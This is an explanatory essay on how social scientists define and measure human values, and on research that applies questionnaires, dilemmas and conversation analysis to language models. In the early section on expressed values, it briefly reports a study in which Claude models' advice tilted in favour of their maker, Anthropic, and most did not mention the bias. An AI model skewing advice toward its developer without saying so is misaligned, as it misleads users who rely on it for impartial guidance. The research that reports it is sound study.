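# What social scientists mean by human values, and whether language models show any

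## What is being asked when someone asks what a language model values?

Social scientists use the term "human values" for broad and lasting preferences for some ways of acting or some outcomes, which a person ranks against one another. Honesty and security are examples. Psychologists have measured people's values for decades, mostly with questionnaires, and in the 2020s researchers began giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have also given the models dilemmas to resolve and studied their ordinary conversations. They want to find out which values, if any, a model's text reflects. People ask chatbots about jobs, friendships and money, and few of those questions have a correct answer that a model could look up.

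Suppose a student asks a chatbot which of two job offers to take. One is a permanent post with decent pay, but the work would bore her. The other is work she would love, at a small company that may not last the year. (Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) open *Values in the Wild* with a similar student.) Any reply has to favour something. Even one that lists the pros and cons and leaves the decision to her puts caution, or her right to choose, above a straight answer. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of the advice models give, treats hedging and balancing as stances too.

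Her dilemma is ordinary. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. In the 1,760 from the careers forum, the most frequent clash was between stability and growth.

### Three ways to look for a value

The obvious way to find out what a model values is to ask it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) gave models a series of scenarios and had them mark whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values. The ten values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list is among the most widely used in the field. In the student's case, a model might mark security as "encourage" and stimulation as "neutral". A *stated value* is one that a model reports or endorses when asked about values.

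A researcher can also study the advice a model gives rather than its reports about itself. This requires a labeller, a person or another model that names the values in a text. Huang and colleagues used Claude models to label about 308,000 real conversations with Claude. If a user complained that his role at work did not suit him, a reply that suggested reshaping the role might be labelled "personal agency", while one that suggested treating the job as a chance to learn might be labelled "professional growth". A value found this way, in an answer to an ordinary request, is an *expressed value*. The labeller has to interpret, and Huang and colleagues concede that conversations alone can never fully determine the underlying values.

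Some expressed values show up only when answers are compared, not in any single answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt in which a user is considering leaving for a less interesting job at another company and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. They then changed only the names of the companies. Claude models' answers tilted in favour of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and most didn't mention a bias.

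The last approach is to make the model choose. Chen and colleagues gave three models each dilemma with its two options and told them to return only the option they chose. An *enacted value* is a value inferred from which action a model chooses when actions compete. All three models chose options labelled as exploration and growth at a higher rate than options labelled as security and stability, which suggests that they would tell the student to take the risk somewhat more often than not. But inferring values from these choices is imprecise, because GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, had assigned a single value to each option, and real options rarely have just one. The student might take the secure job to support her parents, and the option would still be labelled "security". The three models also did nothing beyond naming an option. Other experiments let a model act as an agent inside a simulated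 situation, which comes closer to the ordinary meaning of acting on a value.

These approaches may not agree. A model could mark security as worth encouraging, write the student a warm reply about following her passion, and pick the secure job when forced to choose.

### Why one question gets many answers

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing on models, write this as

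$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers, usually billions of them, that training has set. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

Any randomness in a reply comes from how the program picks each token. Suppose a reply to the student begins "I would take the", and the model gives "secure" a probability of 0.55 and "riskier" 0.45. If the program always picks the most likely token, she reads "secure" every time. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, she reads "riskier" nearly half the time, and the rest of the reply will probably justify whichever word was picked. A setting called temperature controls how varied the sampling is, and at zero the program always picks the most likely token.

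So a single answer is weak evidence. Betley and colleagues draw many answers to each prompt and compare the distributions. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, drew ten answers per question and put the standard error at about 0.15 when a model splits evenly, so six answers out of ten for the secure job could easily come from a model with no lean at all. Chen and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero, which gives stable answers but makes a model that leans 55 to 45 look the same as one that leans 99 to 1.

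The probabilities come from two phases of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, articles and websites, which contains plenty of advice both to play it safe and to follow your heart. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, using example answers and people's judgements of which answers are better. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through post-training and found that the example answers largely set their value profiles. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers changed the profiles little with the usual datasets, because the two answers in a pair reflected nearly the same values. The profiles did change when the researchers deliberately widened that difference. So if a chatbot steers the student towards security, the main reason may be the example answers that someone chose for its training.

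Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, someone studying the model is dealing with something roughly like a character in a story. In the post introducing the account, Anthropic says it does not know how complete the account is, or whether post-training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

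Text placed before the question can change the character again. A system prompt is a set of instructions that whoever deploys the chatbot puts before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. If a bank deploys the chatbot with instructions to be prudent, the student will probably hear more about the secure job, and it would be odd to attribute the bank's caution to the model. Researchers often go further and tell the model to answer as a persona, such as a sixty-year-old accountant. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared the internal components involved when a model expresses a value from training with those involved when a prompt calls for the value, and found that they only partly overlap. A result obtained with a persona therefore describes the model and the prompt together, and may not hold for the model without the prompt.

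### What a good measurement needs

Much of the evidence consists of correlations, numbers that show how closely two sets of scores go together. If we rank ten values by importance, once from a model's questionnaire answers and once from its advice, identical rankings give a correlation of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give something near 0.

A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Alexander and Kling found a case of reliability without validity. They adapted a survey about the worth of cleaner water and asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a clean-up at a given yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round draws, which is more consistent than any panel of humans would be. But it voted yes at both \$20 and \$3,000, and when the researchers asked it for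 the most a somewhat richer household should pay, its median answers ran from \$575 to \$1,650. The yes votes therefore didn't measure the worth of the water. They may have reflected a pull towards the word "yes" or towards the order of the options, which the researchers had not yet tested.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) checked both properties on 17 models with standard tests of sexism, racism and morality. Changing the colon after "Your answer" to a question mark left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged for most models. Reversing the answer scale, so that it ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. The same reversal barely affects people's answers. About 92.5% of the forced choices in Chen and colleagues'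 study stayed the same when the order of the options was swapped, so reliability seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

The results on validity were worse. Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for male and female candidates and looked for stereotyped language. Models that scored lower for sexism on the test tended to write more sexist letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth.

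The root of the trouble is that these tests were validated on humans. Psychologists validate a questionnaire by giving it to many people and checking that the items meant to measure one thing rise and fall together from person to person, and that people with high scores behave differently from people with low ones. These checks provide evidence about people, and it isn't even clear how to run equivalent ones on a model. The usual statistics need a sample of individuals who differ from each other, and researchers disagree about whether a model is one respondent or many. Ye and colleagues say that using these tests on models is like carrying a test from one culture into another without first checking that the concept means the same thing there.

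In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with the replies they were likely to give to real queries. They took 104 queries, each with five possible replies that earlier human raters had helped link to particular values, and computed the probability of each reply under eight open-source models. They used these probabilities to rank Schwartz's ten values for each model, then compared the ranking with the model's questionnaire results. Two versions of the questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only about 0.3 with the replies. Among the human raters, by contrast, questionnaire scores helped predict which replies a person found close to their own thinking. The replies were fixed in advance rather than written freely by the models, but the gap is still hard to dismiss.

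But people's choices don't closely match the values they report, either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares questionnaire answers with choices in realistic scenarios and reports a correlation of 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models.

### Describing a value, reflecting it, and ought to have it

Song and colleagues partly explain their gap by noting that questionnaire items tend to reveal what they measure, and that models can recognise it. A model that recognises a question about kindness can give the agreeable answer, as a job applicant can. When the researchers reworded the items to hide what they measured, the models' answers to items about the same value became less consistent.

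The applicant and the model both show knowledge of values. A capable model can define hedonism, explain why some cultures prize obedience, and write the student a persuasive letter in favour of either job. Being able to define hedonism doesn't make a model hedonistic, just as containing an article on hedonism doesn't make an encyclopedia hedonistic. Saying that a model's text *reflects* a value is a stronger claim. It means that when an answer could go either way, the text repeatedly favours one side, and the value describes that pattern well.

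Betley and colleagues use "values" for preferences that follow some general principle, such as favouring outcomes that are good for the world. They warn that attributing such a preference to a model can be mistaken, and they don't assume that a model which favours something in one context will favour it in the next. Huang and colleagues likewise describe patterns in a model's responses without making claims about what the model is like inside. Whether a model can have values in the full sense that social scientists intend depends on what that sense requires.

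Which values a model *ought* to have is a different kind of question. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also covers how to align a model's values towards a desired target, but somebody has to choose the target, and measurement can't determine which one is right. If researchers proved that chatbots nudge students towards the risky job, some readers would call the advice reckless and others would think students need the encouragement. More sampling would not settle that disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that the models they studied favoured growth over connection with other people, and they worry that this tendency, repeated across many users, could make advice more uniform. The finding could be right even if the worry is misplaced. Still, anyone who wants to change what chatbots tell students needs to know which way their answers lean now.

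## How do social scientists define a value?

The word "value" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean the worth of an object, as in "the film has artistic value", or a standard by which a person judges films, job offers and other people, as in "I have my values". Psychologists who study human values mean the standards, and Steinert (2023), in *Interdisciplinary Value Theory*, notes that most of them now use the singular "value" only for the worth of an object.

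Social scientists have found it harder to agree on what these standards are. When the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn reviewed the literature in 1951, he found authors treating values as attitudes, motives, objects, customs and measurable quantities. All he could find them generally agreeing on was that values somehow concern what ought to be rather than what is. Later authors agree more, but they still differ over some basic cases, such as whether pleasure can be a value.

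### From interests to guiding principles

Psychologists first defined values in terms of motivation. In 1931 Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published what Steinert counts as the first psychological theory of value. They borrowed six types of person from the German philosopher Eduard Spranger: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. A theoretical person mainly pursues truth and a political person mainly pursues power, though most people are a mixture. For Allport and Vernon, a value combined an interest, which starts a person's behaviour and keeps it going, with an attitude, which affects how the person sees and judges things. In the same wood, an economic person might notice the price of the timber, an aesthetic person the light and a theoretical person the rare mosses. Allport's lasting contribution was the idea that a value is a motivating force that runs through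 a whole personality.

Kluckhohn's own definition emphasized justification. He wrote that a value is a conception of the desirable, distinctive of an individual or characteristic of a group, that influences how they select among the "modes, means, and ends of action" open to them. Following the philosopher John Dewey, he distinguished what a person desires from what is desirable, meaning what the person feels or thinks it proper to want. In one of his examples, a football player badly wants to get drunk after his first big game, but he also cares about achievement and about loyalty to his team, and he thinks he ought to want that loyalty.

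"Desirable" here means desirable to the person or group that holds the value. A gangster who prizes loyalty to his gang holds loyalty as a value, whatever anyone else thinks of the gang. The encyclopedia article *Values Theory and Research* states that research on values "does not presuppose which values are best".

Kluckhohn chose the word "conception" because nobody can observe a value directly. A researcher infers it from what people say and do, much as a linguist infers a grammar from speech. He treated even the sentence "people ought to help each other" as a sign of a value, not the value itself. He also allowed for values that people rarely or never put into words, as long as an observer could state them in terms the person could understand and agree or disagree with. He left out instincts and bodily needs because they fail this condition.

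In their two-part encyclopedia entry *Values*, Williams and Albert describe Kluckhohn's definition as one of the more widely accepted, but also as a "highly socialized" view that rules out purely hedonic values, meaning pleasure sought for its own sake. They place the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry at the other extreme. He counted anything of interest to a human being as a value, a definition so broad that it would include coffee and cocaine. Williams and Albert prefer to start with a broad definition and narrow it for particular purposes, since a narrow one can make researchers overlook whatever it excludes.

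In 1973 the psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that one mode of conduct or end-state is preferable to its opposite, whether personally or socially. Modes of conduct are ways of behaving, such as politeness or courage, and end-states are conditions of life or of the world, such as self-respect or equality. Rokeach listed eighteen of each and proposed that everybody holds all thirty-six. He thought people differ in how they rank them, and that this ranking is a large part of who they are. Two people can both value honesty, for example, but only one may put it first when it conflicts with another value.

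Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who compared IBM employees around the world, was interested in cultures as well as individuals. He defined a value as a "broad tendency to prefer certain states of affairs over others". This is the least demanding of the major definitions, because the person doesn't have to think the preferred state of affairs is proper or be ready to defend it. Read literally, it would count a heavy drinker's tendency to prefer being drunk to being sober as a value.

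Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, found widespread agreement in the literature on five features of a value. It is a belief, it concerns desirable end-states or modes of conduct, it applies across situations, it guides how people choose or judge actions, people and events, and it is ranked by importance among other values. Security and independence have all five features, while thirst and a preference for blue ties do not.

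Schwartz's own definition, which he had put in similar terms in 1992, changes the first feature by defining values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or a group. He wanted to classify values by their content, but the number of specific values one could study is almost infinite. Treating each value as the expression of a goal let him group values by goal, which is how he arrived at his list of ten. He also thought this approach explained how values motivate people. Goals give action a direction and an emotional intensity, and people use them to justify what they have done.

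The psychologist Kurt Lewin, however, had argued that a value like fairness guides people while they pursue more concrete goals and isn't itself a goal they try to reach. The student choosing between two jobs could achieve the goal of signing a permanent contract by June, but if she values security, it will matter to her again when she rents a flat.

### What the short formula leaves out

Summaries of this literature sometimes define values simply as broad preferences about courses of action or outcomes. The last two match Rokeach's modes of conduct and end-states, but this short definition keeps only preference and breadth from the longer ones.

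A preference means favouring one thing over another, so a person who is indifferent between tradition and novelty holds neither as a value. Breadth means that the preference applies to many situations. Obedience can matter at school, at work, in sport and among friends, but wanting to obey one manager because she is usually right is too narrow to be a value. Breadth is a matter of degree, so none of the definitions could give a cut-off. In Steinert's account of Schwartz's theory, a value matters in situations that have implications for it, so even a broad value such as honesty may have little bearing on some choices, such as which socks to wear.

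Desirability is the first element to be lost. In some versions of the formula, only the word "appropriate", placed before "courses of action", expresses Kluckhohn's distinction between what people want and what they think it right to want. Without that word, the formula is close to Hofstede's definition and has the same problem with the drinker.

The formula also omits relative importance, and the loss is bigger than it looks. Write $h$ for honesty, $k$ for kindness, and $\succ$ for "is preferred to". Nearly everybody holds both of these preferences:

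$$h \succ \text{dishonesty}, \qquad k \succ \text{unkindness}$$

They don't imply either $h \succ k$ or $k \succ h$. But a person has to decide between the two when a friend asks for an opinion on his terrible novel. *Values Theory and Research* gives breathing as an example of something social scientists have little reason to study as a value, because everyone prefers it to asphyxiation. Values become interesting when people rank them differently. Rokeach thought that a person could place every value strictly above or below every other. Schwartz allows ties, which seems more realistic, since few people could say whether they value health more than social order.

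A preference can also be idle. Someone may sincerely prefer a world in which the dodo had survived and never do anything about it, or about conservation generally. Kluckhohn required a value to influence what a person selects, and he held that there is no value without some commitment. The formula allows a value to have this motivating force but doesn't require it.

The formula also leaves out two smaller things that matter, time and judgement. Rokeach called values enduring, although they can still change. Steinert describes research by Anat Bardi and colleagues in which the values of people who moved from Poland to Britain shifted to fit their new surroundings. People also use their values to judge other people's conduct, government policies and events they had no part in. A retired judge who no longer has to choose between mercy and order may still feel strongly about a criminal sentence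 she reads about in the newspaper.

With the missing pieces added, a value is a broad and lasting preference for a way of acting or an outcome. The person who holds it considers it desirable, ranks it against other values, and is at least sometimes motivated by it.

### Coffee, cravings, fear and lies

Definitions like these are easiest to judge on borderline cases. Kluckhohn discusses a man who prefers spinach to broccoli. If the man just likes spinach better, Kluckhohn calls this a mere preference, because it needs no justification. If he defends his choice by pointing to the vitamins, it becomes one of his values "by definition". Kluckhohn seems right about the mere preference, and liking coffee is usually one too. But counting the defended choice as a value is too generous. A man who eats spinach for the vitamins values health, and he would presumably switch to broccoli if a doctor told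 him it was better for him. Schwartz handles the case better by requiring a value to apply across situations. A preference for spinach, like one for blue ties, is too specific to qualify, whatever the reasons for it.

Coffee can still be connected to a value. Suppose a woman drinks only fair-trade coffee and thinks other coffee exploits farmers. She has an *attitude*, a settled judgement about a particular object or situation. Rokeach saw an attitude as a cluster of beliefs about its object, some factual (farmers earn little from ordinary coffee) and some evaluative (this is wrong). The value behind her attitude might be social justice, which could also shape her opinions on rent, wages and schools.

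An attitude can also reflect several values. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz describes a survey of more than 35,000 Europeans in 2002–3 that asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to universalism (tolerance and concern for everyone's welfare) or to hedonism tended to agree, while those who gave more weight to conformity or tradition tended to disagree. You could not tell from a person's answer alone which of these values lay behind it.

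An addict's craving is a harder case. It has far more motivating force than most people's values, and it has some breadth, since it can last for years and persist across situations. But it may lack desirability. An addict who hates his habit wants the drug but doesn't think it proper to want it, which is the gap Kluckhohn had in mind. The craving is closer to a *need*, which in Williams and Albert's account comes from a deficiency or disruption, as thirst does. They add that a value can itself produce a need, such as the need to be rid of a bad conscience.

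But not every addict hates his habit. Imagine a drinker who says that life is short and pleasure is the point of it, and who lives accordingly. Schwartz lists pleasure as a value, so the drinker appears to have a value, which he pursues by drinking. By Kluckhohn's definition, as Williams and Albert read it, he does not. The drinker's philosophy may also be just an excuse. Kluckhohn conceded that a value is sometimes little more than a rationalisation of something people want anyway. Asking people for their reasons therefore helps separate values from cravings, but not reliably.

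Someone who never shoplifts because she is afraid of being arrested is following a *norm*, a rule about what particular kinds of people should do in particular circumstances. Values are more general and provide grounds for accepting or rejecting norms. In Williams and Albert's example, the norm that a teacher must not show favouritism in grading may draw on equality, honesty and humanitarianism at once. The more general a norm is, the harder it is to distinguish from a value. "Be honest" looks like a norm, but it gives little guidance until somebody specifies what counts as honest in a tax return or a eulogy.

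The frightened shopper follows the norm without holding the value that usually supports it. For Kluckhohn, a standard is not a value unless the person has internalised it, and the shopper would steal if the cameras were off. She may still hold a different value. Schwartz counts conformity among his ten values, and he notes that conformity, unlike benevolence, promotes cooperation as a way of avoiding bad outcomes for oneself. If the shopper believes that a sensible person stays out of trouble, and applies this at work and with her neighbours, then her fear is part of a value. A researcher who saw only that she did not steal could not tell whether the reason was honesty, conformity or fear alone.

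The last case is a man who prizes honesty and tells lies. The word "honesty" names both a value and a *trait*. A trait is an enduring tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, while a value is something a person finds important. The liar lacks the trait but may still hold the value. Steinert points out that people may explain their actions by their traits but justify them by their values. For example, a man might explain that he told a woman something because he's blunt, or justify telling her by saying she had a right to know. He could offer that justification even if he weren't blunt.

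Williams and Albert say that values are "by definition distinct from conduct". A society that punishes liars evidently expects some lying, and its value system consists of what people hope for or require, not what they do. So a man can lie and still value honesty. But a value is also supposed to influence the selection of behaviour, and there must be some limit to how many lies he can tell before the claim that he values honesty becomes empty. Schwartz's wording helps here, since a value may guide the *evaluation* of behaviour as well as its selection. If the man feels ashamed of his lies, admires people who tell the truth at a cost to themselves, and lies somewhat less than he otherwise would, then honesty has some influence on him. If he does none of this, the only sign that he values honesty is that he says he does.

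The definitions don't specify how much a value must influence behaviour. According to *Values Theory and Research*, the sociologist Michael Hechter was so sceptical about the link between values and behaviour that he suggested social scientists stop using the term.

### Are preferences too thin to capture values?

Economists mostly avoid these difficulties by working with something simpler. In their usage goods have value and people have preferences. A preference ordering is a relation $\succsim$ over a set of options, where $x \succsim y$ means that the person finds $x$ at least as good as $y$. Economists usually assume that the ordering is complete, so that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, so that if $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$ then $x \succsim z$. When the set of options is finite, these two assumptions guarantee that a utility function $u$ exists with

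$$x \succsim y \iff u(x) \ge u(y)$$

Only the order of the numbers matters. If $u$ assigns 2 to coffee and 1 to tea, the person prefers coffee to tea, but we can't tell from these numbers how strongly or why.

All the cases above fit into such an ordering, but the ordering can't distinguish between them. The coffee drinker ranks coffee over tea, the addict ranks the drug over abstinence, the shopper ranks paying over stealing, and the liar ranks a convenient lie over the truth.

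The economist Amartya Sen, one of the critics of this approach, suggested in 1977 that people can rank whole rankings as well as options. An addict might have the ranking $R_1$, which puts the drug above abstinence, but wish he had $R_2$, which puts abstinence first. His ranking of $R_2$ over $R_1$ then represents something very like Kluckhohn's difference between the desired and the desirable, using only the kind of rankings economists already use.

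Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, doubt that repairs of this kind are enough. They want "thick" models of value, a term with roots in philosophy and anthropology. A thin evaluative word such as "good" expresses only approval, while a thick one such as "courageous" also describes what is being approved of. They object that a preference ordering records choices regardless of what produced them, including impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same preference ordering whether she is ambitious or giving in to her parents.

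Economists have tried to filter out the distortions, for instance by discounting choices that people make under the influence of addiction, or by asking what people would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that this requires a theory of which conditions distort a choice and what counts as full information, and that such a theory can't be derived from the preferences themselves. Researchers face the same difficulty in deciding what to ask, because they could put endlessly many comparisons to people. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher must already know that a choice between telling the truth and being kind is relevant, and that a choice between two brands of soap isn't.

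They also object that orderings contain no reasons. Someone who values honesty because it makes trust possible may drop a particular rule about honesty on learning that it destroys trust. An ordering would show the change but not why it made sense. Suppose one group ranks free speech above moderating what people post, and another group ranks them the other way round. In an ordering this looks like a difference in taste, such as preferring coffee to tea, although the two groups could argue about it and some of them might change their minds. Edelman and colleagues also criticise AI developers on this point, since training on people's judgements of which answer is better relies on the same kind of comparison. They object to values written as plain text too. An instruction to "be helpful" leaves open whether a model should help a student with a take-home exam by giving her the answers, by refusing,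 or by explaining the ideas behind the questions.

One proposed thick model defines a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that is part of living well, not merely a means to something else. Researchers interview people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and ask what they would consider when wording the answer. The interviews are meant to bring out criteria such as whether the reply is kind or supportive, rather than labels such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

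This seems closer to what people mean by their values than a ranking of outcomes does. But it assumes a view of what values are that other researchers may not share. On this approach, acquiring wealth is not a value because it is only a means. Schwartz, however, gives wealth as an example of a power value, and many people who rate it highly would probably object to being told it isn't one of their values.

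There is also the practical reply that a thin notion can be measured. Anyone can count how often people choose the honest option, and people with quite different theories of honesty can repeat the count in another country or decade. Williams and Albert list several such indicators, including what people say they value, what they choose, what they pay attention to, and what they reward and punish. They treat each as a working definition of value, useful for some purposes and not others, and think that the indicators are more reliable in combination to the extent that they agree. Thick models have no comparable record yet. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

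The objection is strongest when researchers have only choices as evidence. It has less force against the definitions of Kluckhohn and Schwartz, which always included more than an economist's ranking of options. Schwartz asks people to rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, which encourages them to leave out cravings and minor tastes. The rating still doesn't capture reasons. Two people may both give honesty the highest score, one because she thinks trust depends on it and the other because her religion forbids lying. They would agree about most lies but might disagree about lying to the police to protect a refugee.

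## How are values measured in people, and do they predict behaviour?

Psychologists mostly measure values by asking people about them, and the way they ask affects the answers. Rokeach had people rank values, while Schwartz had people rate them. Schwartz later wrote a second questionnaire that doesn't mention values.

### Ranking, rating and describing other people

Rokeach asked people to rank his eighteen end-states by importance, and then his eighteen modes of conduct. Someone might rank family security first among the end-states and an exciting life last. Ranking stops people from claiming that every value is extremely important. The ranks in each list always add up to 171 (1 + 2 + … + 18), so one value can move up only if another moves down.

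But ranks don't show how much more a person cares about one value than another. Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker argued in 1993 that people may not be ranking the same things, since "freedom" might mean free elections to one person and leaving her parents' house to another. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, Schwartz added that Rokeach had picked his items without a theory and had missed important ones, such as power and tradition. He also thought the task was too abstract for people with little schooling.

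In the Schwartz Value Survey (1992), people rate 56 or 57 specific values, depending on the version, as guiding principles in their lives. Each value has a short explanation, such as "correcting injustice, care for the weak" for "social justice". The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Most of its points are positive because most people find most values at least somewhat important. A person's score for a broad value is the average of their ratings of several specific values. For benevolence, these are helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible.

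Rating is easier than ranking a long list, but it brings back the problem that ranking had solved, since some people give nearly everything a high number. Suppose Maria and Tom both average 5.4 on the benevolence items, but Maria's mean rating across the whole survey is 4.2 and Tom's is 5.0. *Centring* subtracts each person's own mean from each of their scores:

$$c_{pv} = x_{pv} - \bar{x}_p$$

Here $x_{pv}$ is person $p$'s score on value $v$, and $\bar{x}_p$ is that person's mean rating. Maria's centred score for benevolence is 5.4 − 4.2 = 1.2 and Tom's is 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.4, so benevolence is well above Maria's average but only slightly above Tom's. If both also scored 4.8 on security, Maria's centred score would be 0.6 and Tom's −0.2, so security would be above average for her and below average for him.

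Schwartz defends such corrections by arguing that people act on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure relative importance. Researchers more often leave the scores unchanged and hold each person's mean rating constant in the statistical analysis, which serves the same purpose. Both methods treat Tom's high ratings as a habit of using the top of the scale. But he may really care about more things than Maria does, in which case the correction removes accurate information about him.

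The other questionnaire, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, was meant for people who found the survey hard. It consists of short descriptions of imaginary people, matched to the respondent's gender. One wants to be rich and own expensive things. Another likes to think up new ideas and do things in his own way. The respondent rates each portrait by ticking one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". If he says he is like the first man, the researcher infers that he values power. Schwartz and his colleagues simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel could follow it. Schwartz proposed a version for the European Social Survey with 21 portraits, two for each of his ten values and a third for universalism, and estimated that it would take five or six minutes.

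People's answers to the portraits are fairly stable. When Israeli students answered twice, two weeks apart, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security. Over six weeks in Germany, they ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. Individuals' scores match less well across the two questionnaires. Among Israeli students who took both, the correlations between their two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. But the students' average scores for the ten values correlated at 0.95 between questionnaires. So a researcher can say with some confidence what a group of students values most, but with much less confidence what any one student values most.

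Part of the trouble is that each score rests on only a few portraits, which Schwartz chose to capture different sides of a value. The power items, for instance, cover both wealth and authority, and many people want wealth without authority over others.

### How ten values form a circle

Schwartz derived his ten values from three things any human group has to deal with: people's bodily needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the group's survival. For example, he included conformity because he reasoned that no group could last if its members never restrained impulses that hurt others. He then predicted which values would go together and which would conflict. Chasing success tends to get in the way of helping people, but it fits well with seeking authority over them. Someone who submits to custom will find it easy to submit to other people's expectations and hard to live adventurously.

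The table lists the ten values in order around the circle, starting from stimulation. The last column shows how the Israeli students' stimulation scores on the portraits correlated with their survey scores for each of the ten values, with their mean ratings held constant.

| Value | Central goal | Correlation with stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | 0.70 |
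| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | 0.49 |
| Achievement | personal success by society's standards | 0.06 |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources | 0.07 |
| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self | −0.35 |
| Conformity | restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | −0.42 |
| Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | −0.24 |
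| Benevolence | welfare of the people one is close to | −0.21 |
| Universalism | tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | −0.16 |
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | 0.27 |

The correlations fall as we move away from stimulation, reach their lowest point at conformity, and then climb back. A student who scored high on stimulation tended to score high on hedonism and self-direction, its neighbours, and low on security and conformity. (The student in the first section, with one secure job offer and one exciting one, had to choose between values on opposite sides of the circle.)

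To get from correlations to a circle, researchers use a technique called multidimensional scaling. If you had a list of driving times between cities but no map, you could draw a rough map by placing the cities so that short drives became short distances. Multidimensional scaling does this with correlations. The computer puts a point on a flat surface for each item in the questionnaire and moves the points around until, as nearly as possible,

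$$r_{ij} > r_{kl} \;\Rightarrow\; d_{ij} < d_{kl}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between items $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their points. Researchers then check whether the items meant to express the same value, such as "obedient" and "politeness" for conformity, have landed in the same region, and whether the regions follow the predicted order.

Schwartz's map of values has two dimensions. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

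Some of the opposition between values comes from arithmetic. If ten centred scores vary equally and add up to zero, the average correlation between them must be −1/9, or about −0.11, even if nobody feels any conflict between their values. But a correlation of −0.42 is much stronger than that, and the arithmetic can't explain why stimulation opposes conformity rather than hedonism.

The circle also describes differences between people. It is based on the fact that, compared with other people, those who rate stimulation higher tend to rate conformity lower. That makes it plausible that a single person feels pulled between the two, but isn't direct evidence that they do.

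Because the values form a continuum, the borders between them are partly a matter of convenience. In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen values. They split universalism into concern for other people, care for nature and tolerance, and separated power over people from power through wealth. They also added values such as humility and "face", the protection of one's public image. Researchers who need less detail can use only the four broad groups.

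### Is the circle universal?

Schwartz's 1992 study used 40 samples from 20 countries, about 9,000 people. By the time he wrote his proposal for the European Social Survey, he had data from 64,271 people in 67 countries. The evidence for the nineteen values was narrower at first, with 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. The claim of universality is about how the values are arranged in a circle, so two people can share that arrangement and still disagree completely about which values matter most.

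In practice, people rank values fairly similarly. According to *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (2018), Schwartz and Bardi found in 2001 that samples from more than 56 countries tended to put benevolence first, followed by self-direction and universalism, with stimulation, tradition and power last. Schwartz and Bardi argue that benevolence ranks first because it gives people an inner motive to cooperate, which every group needs.

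A more sceptical explanation is that people everywhere know it sounds better to care about friends than about money. Schwartz cites evidence from Finland and Israel that people who tend to present themselves in a flattering light don't rate values as more important than other people do. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that nearly everybody gives the same flattering answer.

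Another objection is that the samples were too narrow. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, notes that the 1992 data came mostly from teachers and college students in mainly Western countries, and that China did not fit the expected pattern. The larger collection also relied heavily on students and teachers, and only 16 of its samples represented a whole country or region. When researchers reached people with less schooling, a few of the ten values were not clearly distinct, even with the portraits. This happened among Black South Africans and among twelve-year-old Ugandan girls. The older survey had done much worse in both countries, so some apparent exceptions to the circle may have been failures of the questionnaire.

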